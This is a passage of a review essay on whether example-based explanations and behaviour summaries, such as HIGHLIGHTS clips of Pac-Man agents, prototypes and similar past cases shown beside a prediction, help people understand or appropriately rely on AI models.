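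### Recognising a line without knowing the rule

A student might wrongly conclude from the six charts that the predictor is very accurate, because the horizontal gap between its line and the price is small. If she were trading shares, this mistake could cost her a lot of money. Yet she may get all four questions right by choosing the candidate that stays closest to the price, as long as the wrong candidates stray further from it. She would then get the same score as a student who notices only that the line is jittery and looks for the same jitter, or one who works out that the model repeats the last price.

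People can sort price charts by their look. *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2010) reported on an online game in which players saw two moving charts, one replaying real market prices and the other showing the same price changes in random order. Players clicked on the chart they thought was real and learned at once whether they were right. The 78 players made 8,015 guesses across eight sets of financial data, and in every set they beat chance by a margin that luck would produce at most one time in 200. Nobody knows the rule that generates market prices, so no player could have stated it. One player described using texture, and said that the real line was smoother in some sets and noisier in others and that, after some practice, the choice often took less than a second. Finance professionals got 73.6 per cent right and everyone else 72.2 per cent, so professional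 knowledge seems to have made almost no difference.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues suspect that the players did so well because they got immediate feedback. Participants in the stock-prediction study had no similar practice round, but they did have six charts they knew to be genuine, and they could learn the texture of real charts from those in the same way.

*Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) surveys experiments that found a similar gap between what people can do and what they can describe. In artificial-grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then classify new strings better than chance without being able to state the rules. In other experiments, people got better with practice at controlling a simulated system without improving as much at describing what they were doing. Such knowledge appears to be tied to surface features and to break down when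 the task changes. A student who had learned the texture of the predictor's forecasts might therefore fail if the next chart had a different scale or showed a much less volatile share.

People in these experiments may be more aware than they seem. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* argues that researchers often infer a lack of awareness from a test that found none, when a small sample or a noisy measure could easily have missed it. On that view, many of the students who picked the right line could have said something true about it if asked well. The dispute matters less here because Eini Porat and colleagues did ask. The students wrote down how they thought the model worked before they saw any of the candidates, so their answers would show what they had learned from the summary alone.

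Researchers can score such answers. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts in the order that one of 25 algorithms had ranked them, without explaining the algorithm. After practising with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They also described the algorithm in their own words, and two researchers, whose scores agreed closely, rated each description from 0, for no real match with the true rule, to 3, for a complete match. On this scale, a student who wrote that the stock predictor repeats the last price with some noise would earn a 3, and one who thought it used company earnings a 0. If the students who scored highest on the four questions also wrote the best descriptions, texture matching would be a much less plausible explanation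 of their success.

The experiment by Popowski and colleagues also suggests that the stock-prediction result depends on the kind of test. They expected people to predict an algorithm only if it used a concept that comes readily to mind, amounted to a single concept, and applied the concept as a person would. They treated added noise as a failure of the last condition. Participants did best with algorithms that met all three conditions and were close to guessing with those that failed any of them. The stock predictor's noise would also make its exact output hard to forecast. In an identification task, however, noise can help, because a jittery line stands out next to two smooth ones. Students might therefore have recognised the predictor easily but still done badly at predicting its output.

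The predictor's simplicity did not guarantee that the students would succeed. In the social media experiment, people struggled even with algorithms that only counted certain words, apparently because nobody thought of counting them. Repeating the last price may be easier to think of, at least for students used to graphs. The students' scores therefore cannot show how people would do with an equally simple predictor whose rule was less obvious, or with a complicated one.

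### The claim in the abstract

Eini Porat and colleagues' primary goal was to find out whether an INSIGHTS summary enhances understanding. They describe the same nine-point advantage over ProtoDash differently in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they write that participants who saw an INSIGHTS summary "exhibit an enhanced understanding of the model's overall behavior". In the results section, they report the advantage as only marginally significant, and in the discussion they write that "the overall improvement was not statistically significant".

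"Enhanced" in the abstract most naturally means better than with ProtoDash, but that difference was not statistically significant. More charitably, it could mean better than guessing, but this was also true of the ProtoDash group, so it gives no reason to single out INSIGHTS. It could also mean better than with no summary, but the study did not test this because every participant saw a summary.

Medical researchers call it spin when a report makes a result sound more favourable than its main measurement warrants, whether or not anyone intended to mislead. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found it in 53 of 93 abstracts of heart-disease trials whose main result was not significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer, most often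 as optimistic wording and sometimes as emphasis on secondary results or particular subgroups. The stock-prediction paper has some of the same features, since it stresses the harder questions and graduate students. It is probably more candid than many of those trials, because it gives the p-value and says plainly that the improvement was not significant, but both appear only after the abstract, so the many people who read only the abstract will miss them.

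The scores also don't show that the two summaries are equally good. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* makes the general point that a non-significant result is ambiguous, and four questions per person is a coarse measure. INSIGHTS may well have the advantage its designers expected. The scores firmly support only the conclusion that students who had studied six charts, chosen by either method, could pick one very simple predictor out of three candidates about seven times in ten.

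## Do well-chosen summaries help people understand a model or agent?

The stock-prediction study did not test randomly chosen examples, but other researchers have compared deliberately chosen examples with random ones, mostly using agents that play simple games. People who saw the deliberately chosen examples usually made better judgments about the agents. The size of the benefit depended on the task and on how people reasoned from what they saw. None of these experiments included people who saw no examples.

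### Sorting photographs of animals

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms with people in 2016. Each question showed photographs of six groups of one kind of animal (for foxes, the groups included red foxes and kit foxes), and participants had to pick which group a new photograph belonged to. The conditions differed in which photographs represented each group.

| Photographs representing each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
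|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All photographs | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used equal numbers of photographs, so the criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. In the last condition, participants could look at all the photographs, at least a hundred per group. They took the longest and did no better than with a random selection. One participant said that prototypes and criticisms let them avoid the confusion of searching many images for hidden patterns.

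Four people took part, which is too few to support any of this firmly. With prototypes alone, the standard deviation of the scores was 41 percentage points, more than three times the 12.5-point gain from including criticisms. Kim and colleagues called the experiment a pilot and planned a larger one. The pilot also tested what people knew about groups of images, not about a predictor.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

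Amir and Amir tested whether HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people choose between agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. The clips did not show the score.

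In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: those from HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play. The first clips are roughly what someone would see if they watched from the start and ran out of time.

Amir and Amir report odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing correctly under two kinds of summary. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. HIGHLIGHTS had an odds ratio of 2.38 against random clips. If 60 per cent of people chose correctly with random clips, that would correspond to 78 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds ratio for HIGHLIGHTS against the opening clips was 12.09.

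The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while random clips were enough to separate the best agent from the worst. The opening clips misled people when they compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent took risks early, and participants often gave its riskiness as a reason for choosing the worst.

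A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that avoids similar clips. Participants again did better with HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 3.06) and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5.15) than with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only when participants compared the two weaker agents, the hardest pair, where the odds ratio was 4.2. This may be because the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching that agent, which participants often mentioned when explaining their answers. That clip pointed them to the right answer, but a clip of a rare mistake by the better agent could have swayed them just as much.

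People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. On the middle pair in the first experiment, people were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they do not know what it left out.

### Important moments and ordinary ones

The three agents in that experiment differed in skill. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) used Pac-Man agents that differed in their goals. One played for the usual points, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the last received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers divided 134 people into four groups of about 33. Two groups saw important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw random moments, which were mostly ordinary play. The researchers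 made ten random summaries and distributed them among the participants so that one lucky or unlucky draw wouldn't decide the result.

One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. Participants chose the better player in each of three pairs and selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

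| Summary | Chose the better player | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.5 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.5 |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without the maps, people who saw important moments made better choices of player (p = 0.014) and of objects (p = 0.008). With the maps, the difference in choosing players was no longer significant, but the difference in choosing objects was larger. People who had seen important moments were also more likely to name an agent's actual goal when describing its strategy in their own words. This is better evidence of understanding than a correct choice of player, since someone can tell that an agent plays well without knowing what it is trying to do.

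The maps themselves helped little. They may have improved the written descriptions when people also saw important moments (p = 0.088), but participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave. Among people who saw random moments, those with maps scored half as well on objects as those without. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved scores, so their test could not detect harm.

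*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the maps with bar charts of the reward an agent expected from each source. One agent in a driving simulation, for example, earned 8 for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities in either the driving simulation or Pac-Man. The bar charts helped more than the choice of moments. Showing important moments helped in Pac-Man, and combining them with the charts helped further when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

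The bars had an advantage because the question was about priorities, which the bars showed almost directly. They also came with still images, while people without bars watched short videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. Even so, the result suggests that when people need to know one particular thing about an agent, showing them that thing may work better than choosing better clips.

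### Only good moments, only bad moments

A summary made up entirely of true examples can still leave a false impression. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. One of their three agents played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another detected cars from so far away that it hesitated, often ran out of moves and reached only level 2. The third had received such a heavy penalty for falling into the river that it would not try to cross and never left level 1.

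Sequeira and Gervasio made eleven kinds of summary for each of three agents. Most contained four clips of about five seconds. The researchers called the agents "players" because they wanted participants to believe that people were playing. They asked how far each player could get and whether it needed help to improve. After dropping five people who had failed a quiz or rushed, they had 77 participants. Each participant judged all three agents from six kinds of summary, so about 42 people saw each kind.

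The table shows how far participants' relative ratings of the three agents were from the agents' actual relative performance. Zero is a perfect match, and 1 is the greatest possible mismatch.

| Moments in the summary | How far each agent could get | How much help each needed |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favourable, half unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
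| Agent sure what to do | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Agent unsure what to do | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Half sure, half unsure | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Common | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One run from a bad moment to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only unfavourable moments judged the agents poorly on both questions. They underrated the best agent and thought that all three failed about equally. Favourable moments alone misled people about where the agents spent their time, although the table makes these summaries look fairly harmless. On that question, the mismatch for the hesitant agent was 0.70 with favourable moments alone and 0.33 with an equal mix of favourable and unfavourable moments. Common moments alone and rare moments alone each worked for one question and failed badly on the other, while a mixture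 worked for both. This fits Amir and Amir's warning that viewers need some sense of how often each situation arises.

Balanced summaries were not always better. Showing only moments when the agent was sure what to do gave people a slightly more accurate picture on both questions than mixing sure and unsure moments. The most varied summary, with one clip of each type, gave people a poor idea of how far the agents could get and left them least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think that the variety confused people and that the summary made the agents look worse than they were, since half its clips showed unfavourable, rare or uncertain moments. They did not test whether the mismatches differed significantly from one another, so small differences in the table mean little. The large ones are harder to dismiss, and the agents and their behaviour were the same in every summary.

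### Predicting what an agent will do

Choosing the better of two agents is easier than predicting what either will do next. Lage and colleagues asked 147 people from Mechanical Turk to make such predictions. Participants studied a summary of an agent's behaviour, practised on three predictions and then predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

In one version the agent treated simulated HIV patients. Bar charts showed six measurements from a patient's blood, and the agent chose whether to give each of two drugs, for four possible treatments in all. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help participants. In the other version the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which it valued more than others.

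Half the participants in each version saw a summary made for a learner who copies what the agent did in similar situations. The rest saw one made for a learner who infers the agent's goal. The table compares the participants' scores with those of two simulated learners that saw the same summaries and answered the same nine questions.

| Task | Summary made for | People | Simulated copier | Simulated goal-inferrer | Guessing |
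|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copying | 45% | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| HIV | Inferring the goal | 33% | 33% | 78% | 25% |
| Grid | Copying | 38% | 78% | 22% | 20% |
| Grid | Inferring the goal | 37% | 11% | 100% | 20% |

In the HIV task, people did better with the summary made for copying (p < 0.001). This fits how they described their reasoning, as 78 per cent described looking for a similar patient and only one participant described anything like working out what the drugs were for. But the benefit was small. With that summary, people got about one more of the nine questions right, while the simulated copier got three more.

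The two HIV summaries also differed in ways unrelated to theories of learning. The summary for copying contained twelve separate situations, while the summary for inferring goals contained four sequences of three situations. Successive moments in one patient's treatment are probably similar, so the sequences may have covered fewer kinds of patient. Lage and colleagues used only one summary of each type, so the result might depend partly on those particular examples.

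In the grid task, the choice of summary made no significant difference. People's approaches varied more here. When asked about their reasoning, 15 per cent (11 people) described copying, 27 per cent (20 people) described inferring a goal, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described inferring a goal got 66 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent for those who described copying. Telling everyone to look for a goal might not raise scores that much, because people described their reasoning after the test, and those who had worked out the agent's behaviour may have been better able to say what its goal was.

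Lage and colleagues found mixed evidence that a summary works best when it suits the way a person reasons. One result supports the idea, but the people who inferred a goal did no better with the summary designed for them.

People did worse than the matching simulated learners, partly because they paid attention to different things. Some thought the agent in the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it moved according to colour alone. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts.

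### Summaries in words

People who watch clips have to find the pattern in an agent's behavior themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) instead used a language model to describe the agent's strategy from a written log of 50 games. The model described one agent, which could see only the squares around it, as moving forward until it hit an obstacle and following the wall on its right.

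Admoni and colleagues compared these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, using agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. Of the 192 participants in the analysis, 75.5 per cent thought the text gave a better understanding of the agent's overall behaviour. In a second task, similar to the identification task in the stock-prediction study, participants got either a text or a video summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short recordings. Participants did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and neither kind was significantly better on any of the three questions. On the question about the short-sighted agent, however, participants who read the text were more confident than those who watched the video.

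The design may have hidden a real difference between the formats. Before the identification task, each participant watched two minutes of one agent's play and saw both its text and video summaries. That agent was the answer to one of the three questions, so everyone had help from both formats on that question. The preference for text also doesn't show that the text was accurate. Six graduate students who worked on similar agents rated the accuracy of its points at 0.82 out of 1 on average, and all those who checked one agent's description rejected a statement that the agent frequently checked for walls.

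In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarised the work of teams of robots. Their summary listed which robots did which tasks, and in what order, for the three most common plans in 100 runs. Twenty people used both this summary and a set of flowcharts, one for each robot, to answer questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01).

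That experiment compared two formats, not two selections of examples, and the flowcharts were at a disadvantage because people had to combine several of them to see how the robots cooperated. As with the reward bars, people answered better when the display explicitly showed the relationship they needed. Even though they answered better with the new summary, they rated it significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. By contrast, in the study by Admoni and colleagues, people strongly preferred the text but identified agents no better with it.

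### Better than random, or better than nothing?

When chosen examples work better than random ones, the choice matters, but the chosen examples may not have taught people anything. The random ones may instead have misled them. The opening clips of the best Pac-Man agent did mislead people, and HIGHLIGHTS had its largest advantage over opening clips.

In some tasks, the accuracy expected from guessing can stand in for a group that sees no summary. If people know two Pac-Man players only from clips, then without the clips they would have to guess, and would be right about 50 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, clips of important moments did better than that, with 70 per cent of choices correct. With clips of random moments, 54 per cent were correct, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 to 64, so those clips may not have helped at all.

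A similar argument applies to the HIV task. Besides disguising the names, Lage and colleagues chose test situations in which the agent used the four treatments about equally often, so people could not do well by always naming the same one. A person without a summary would have scored about 25 per cent. People given the less suitable summary still scored 33 per cent, so it probably taught them a little. However, they all answered the same nine questions, so a shared hunch could have been right by chance.

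This reasoning does not work for the animal photographs or the stock charts, because people already know something about both subjects before they start. Such studies need a control group, and sometimes a group that sees random examples. For instance, *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that picks prototypes of an agent's behaviour, which an earlier method relied on people to do. The prototypes are real moments from the agent's recorded behaviour, one for each type of action. Comparing people who see such prototypes with people who get no explanation can show whether the prototypes help. A study also needs a group that sees moments picked at random to show whether the algorithm's selection is responsible.

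Outside an experiment, people can usually get other information besides a summary. Someone who wants to know which Pac-Man player is better can simply ask for the average scores. Amir and Amir removed the score from their clips because it would have given away the answer, and Sequeira and Gervasio did the same. A summary is useful for showing what a score leaves out, such as why an agent does badly. The frog that avoided the river is a good test of this, because it could cross the road but would not jump onto a log. None of the eleven summaries conveyed this well. People who watched them thought the frog needed practice more or less everywhere, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing performance figures alongside the clips.

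Well-chosen summaries helped most when compared with opening clips or random moments, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair of agents. The stock-prediction study compared two deliberate methods, so the other experiments suggest that any difference between them would be modest, and 103 students may have been too few to detect it. There is less reason to expect the large gains to carry over to forecasting models, because all the other experiments except the four-person pilot used agents whose actions a viewer can follow on a screen, mostly in simple games. Ofra Amir also helped run most of those experiments and the stock-prediction study, so much of the evidence comes from people testing methods they had helped invent.

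## Do examples shown beside a single prediction help?

Many systems use examples to support a single output rather than to summarise how a model behaves. A loan officer might see the AI's advice on an application next to two similar applications from last year and their outcomes. People usually like such examples, and in some experiments the examples led them to follow the AI's advice more often, even when it was wrong. Experiments that tested whether people learned to predict what the system would do found no clear gain over seeing its outputs alone. In one small study, where the examples included the AI's past mistakes, people made better decisions.

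### What people think of the system

QuickDraw is a website where people draw something and a neural network tries to recognise it. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of example on 1,150 QuickDraw users. If the network fails to recognise someone's drawing of a pear, a normative explanation shows typical pears from the network's training data, while a comparative explanation shows similar-looking drawings of other things, such as light bulbs.

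After the network failed, users who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and thought it was more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. The experiment measured only opinions, so the comparative examples may still have taught people more. Typical pears mostly show how other people draw pears, while a user who learns that the network confuses pears with light bulbs has good reason to think less of it.

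Examples can also change how people see a mistake. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with a network that reads handwritten digits. A simpler program found similar digits in the training data to use as examples, giving more weight to the features that influenced the network's reading. Participants judged correct and incorrect readings with or without these examples, and the share of errors ranged from 3 to 60 per cent. The examples made errors seem "less incorrect" but did not raise trust, which fell as the share of errors rose from 3 per cent. People still recognised the errors as errors, according to Ford and Keane (2022), who later used the same task with an unfamiliar script in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*.

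*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 349 people, where trust fell once the error rate passed 4 per cent. The two papers used the same kind of paired system and may share some experiments, so they should probably not count as independent confirmation.

It is hard to say whether the more lenient judgments were a good thing. Suppose the network classifies a sloppy 9 as a 4, and the examples are three 4s that look much like it. Someone who sees them may reasonably think the mistake was easy to make. But the digit is still a 9, and a person checking the network's work should not become less sure of that.

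### Learning to predict the system

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) tested understanding more directly. Participants imagined that they had diabetes and decided, with a computer's advice, whether to take more or less insulin than usual. The advice came from an invented system with fixed rules, such as recommending a higher dose after less than six hours' sleep. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule stating when the system would have advised something else. The third group saw the advice with two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had proved correct.

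The 45 participants worked through 18 situations in this way. They then saw 30 new ones without advice, and predicted the system's advice and which of three factors would decide it. Neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264). The paper gives the same test statistic for this result as for the result on factors, which must be a mistake, because a statistic that large would mean a p-value far below 0.05. Van der Waa and colleagues repeatedly state that neither style taught people to predict the system, so the error is probably in the statistic.

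Rules helped people identify the deciding factor (p < 0.001), while examples made no detectable difference (p = 0.796). A rule gives the threshold at which the advice changes, but someone who sees one example on each side of that threshold has to guess where it lies. Van der Waa and colleagues also note that people may need more than 18 situations to work this out. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from examples.

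The comparison group, called "no explanation", also saw examples of the system's behaviour, namely its advice in 18 situations. Its members then identified the deciding factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues think the situations were too intuitive, so some of that accuracy came from common sense. The experiment therefore tested whether showing two extra cases beside each output helps people who already see many outputs, not whether people can learn from examples at all.

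The same is true of the experiment in Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019), *LEAFAGE*. They recruited 114 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the 86 who passed attention checks. Participants imagined they were buying a house and saw a model classify forty houses as high or low in value. Each classification came with feature weights, with similar houses from both classes, with both kinds of explanation, or with no explanation. Participants then predicted how the model would classify another, similar house. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model's prediction.

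| Explanation | Rated understanding | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature weights | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Examples | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Examples and feature weights | 4.13 | 8.56 |

People felt they understood more with any explanation than with none, but feature weights made their predictions significantly worse. Some participants said they could not tell from the weights what change in a feature would alter the prediction. Examples had the highest average prediction score (apparently out of ten), but it did not differ significantly from the score with no explanation.

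Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too simple to show a benefit. The new house resembled the one participants had just seen, so they could often have been right by repeating the model's last answer. Scores were also already above eight without an explanation, which left little room for examples to raise them.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs with an AI's help. They randomly assigned each person to see no explanation, highlighted features, two similar photographs from the training data, or similar photographs with highlighted features. In the second part, participants had to work out which species the AI had suggested for four new photographs, using only the explanation.

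Examples helped most on a question where the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested. People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, did 34 percentage points better on that question than people who saw only highlighting. They did 29 points worse than the highlighting-only group on a question where the AI was right but only one of the photographs matched its suggestion. Each result is based on a single bird, and neither compares people who saw examples with people who had no explanation.

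It is also doubtful that this part of the experiment measured understanding of the model. A participant could succeed by naming the bird in the examples, without knowing why the AI had confused it with the bird in the photograph. Casolin and colleagues raise the same doubt. By contrast, someone predicting the AI's answer before seeing an explanation would need to know what sort of mistake it makes.

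### Better decisions or more agreement?

An early experiment by Cunningham and colleagues supported the idea that people find past cases convincing. Convincing people helps only when the advice is right. Van der Waa and colleagues tested this with another 45 people and a system that was wrong a third of the time. For instance, the system raised the dose for heat only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Participants first made 18 decisions and learned after each whether they had been right, so they could discover that the system made mistakes.

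In the 30 decisions that followed, people who saw examples took the advice more often than people who saw none (p < 0.001), including when it was wrong. Rules had a weaker effect (p = 0.049), which appeared only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one participant who had rarely followed the advice. Neither examples nor rules significantly improved people's decisions (p = 0.192), though the group that saw examples had the highest average accuracy.

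In the first part of the bird experiment, participants named the species in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the photographs and wrong about five. To separate useful agreement from harmful agreement, the table shows how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

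| Explanation | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Examples and highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, accepted more correct advice than people who saw only highlighted features. But they were also more likely to be led away from a correct answer than people who saw no explanation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference ran from 1 to 25 percentage points, so the difference could be trivial or large. Examples seem to have made people more willing to agree without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points between the first and final answers with examples and by 7.2 points with no explanation.

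*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from 26 people. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's predictions. The predictions came with feature weights for eight of the cases and with two similar past cases for each of the other eight. Participants said what they were thinking as they worked.

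With examples, people made the correct decision 71 per cent of the time in both the income and professions tasks. That was better than people working alone, who got about 60 per cent right, and better than the AI, which got 62.5 per cent right on these cases. With feature weights, people got 61 per cent right on income and 64 per cent on professions. The weights led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes, whereas with examples they did about as well when the AI was wrong as they had alone.

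Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and the gain from examples over working alone was statistically significant only for professions (p = 0.04, against 0.07 for income). Some of that gain could have come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and then saw the same cases again. Practice cannot explain why examples did better than feature weights, because those two came in random order. Thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. Many participants worked in technology, and about 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning, so the group may have been unusually quick to spot signs of an unreliable model.

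People's preferences did not reliably match what helped them. Eleven of the 26 people preferred feature weights, but seven of those eleven made better decisions with examples. Buçinca and colleagues had warned in 2020 that such opinions can be misleading.

In a newer experiment, how understandable people found an explanation was also a poor guide to whether it helped them. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's advice alone, or with the advice and either examples, feature weights, rules or counterfactuals. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, yet were more accurate overall with them. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also led people to rely on it more and made the task less demanding.

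Cau and Spano tested counterfactuals separately from other examples, and the improvement they emphasise came from the counterfactuals. A counterfactual is also a kind of example, and it may help because it shows which change would reverse the decision. Like the experiment by Chen and colleagues, theirs measured how well people performed the task, and someone can make better decisions about loans without being able to predict the AI's output for the next one.

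### When examples reveal a mistake and when they hide it

The examples in these experiments contained different information. Chen and colleagues showed the AI's prediction for each past case next to the correct answer, so people could see where it had failed. Casolin and colleagues deliberately left out both the prediction and the correct answer. Van der Waa and colleagues showed only past situations in which the advice had proved correct. Their participants could learn from feedback that the system made mistakes, but not from the examples.

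Chen and colleagues report enough detail to show how much these labels mattered. Across both tasks, people made 208 decisions with examples. The AI was right in 130 of them and wrong in 78.

| AI's predictions for the two past cases | Decisions where AI was right | Decisions where AI was wrong | Correct final decisions when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 37 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
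| Both wrong | 0 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

When both past cases shown beside a prediction were failures, the prediction was always wrong, and people nearly always ended up with the right answer. When both were successes, the chance that the AI was right rose only from 62.5 per cent to 74 per cent. Yet when the AI was wrong despite two past successes, people reached the wrong answer 24 times out of 33. One success and one failure gave people almost no information about whether the AI was right, because that combination was equally common beside right and wrong predictions.

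These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra mistakes in the set of cases, so the percentages would differ in ordinary use. Still, they suggest a plausible reason why the studies disagree. Labels can show people that the AI tends to fail on cases of this kind, while a similar case without a label can only look reassuring or irrelevant. Chen and colleagues offer much the same explanation for an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who chose only past cases that the model had got right and found no advantage for examples over feature-based explanations. However, none of these experiments varied the labels alone, and their tasks and participants also differed.

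The reassurance that examples provide may be particularly harmful when the AI also appears confident. In an earlier stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano describe, people followed confident but wrong AI predictions more often when shown examples than when shown feature-based or rule-based explanations. A trader who sees a confident forecast of a price rise next to a similar chart where the price did rise has two reasons to believe the forecast, but both may come from the same flaw in the model.

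The spoken comments in the study by Chen and colleagues show that people often used examples to work out the answer rather than to understand the AI. One participant said they trusted the correct answers for the similar cases more than they trusted the AI's predictions. Another changed their answer from psychologist to teacher after noticing an organisation in an example that suggested teaching. Such reasoning can improve a decision without teaching someone anything about how the model works. It also took some thought, because copying the answers from the most similar cases would have been right only 60 to 63 per cent of the time.

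Examples also interfered less with people's own judgment than feature weights did. Participants could read a biography first and look at the similar examples afterwards, or ignore them if they already felt sure. The feature weights appeared as coloured highlighting over the text, and one participant complained that it made them "think less". This advantage may come as much from the layout as from the examples, since a designer could put feature weights in a separate panel too.

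Chen and colleagues expected examples to be especially useful to people who know little about the subject, because noticing that the AI has failed on similar cases requires no expertise. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 44 per cent correct to 52.5 per cent with examples. But people selected for a low first score tend to do better the second time even without help, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Five people are too few to tell whether the examples also helped.

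Examples can serve as a warning only if people also accept that the past cases are similar. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues judged similarity for themselves. One called a past case similar because the person worked comparable hours and had a comparable education. Another rejected a case because, at that person's age, the difference between a two-year and a four-year degree could matter. The program had selected both cases using a numerical distance that did not reflect these judgments.

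Adhikari and colleagues designed their method to measure similarity as the model does. It approximates the model near the house in question, z, with a simple formula that gives each feature a weight, w. The dissimilarity of another house, t, is

b(t) = D(wᵀt, wᵀz) × D(t, z),

where D is ordinary distance. The first part is the difference between the houses on the weighted features, and the second is their overall difference. Suppose a model considers only floor area, and z is a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres. One candidate is the same age and has 90 square metres. The other is 40 years old and has 98. If area has a weight of 1 and age a weight of 0, the first candidate scores 10 × 10 = 100 and the second scores 2 × 20.1, or about 40. The method therefore picks the second house.

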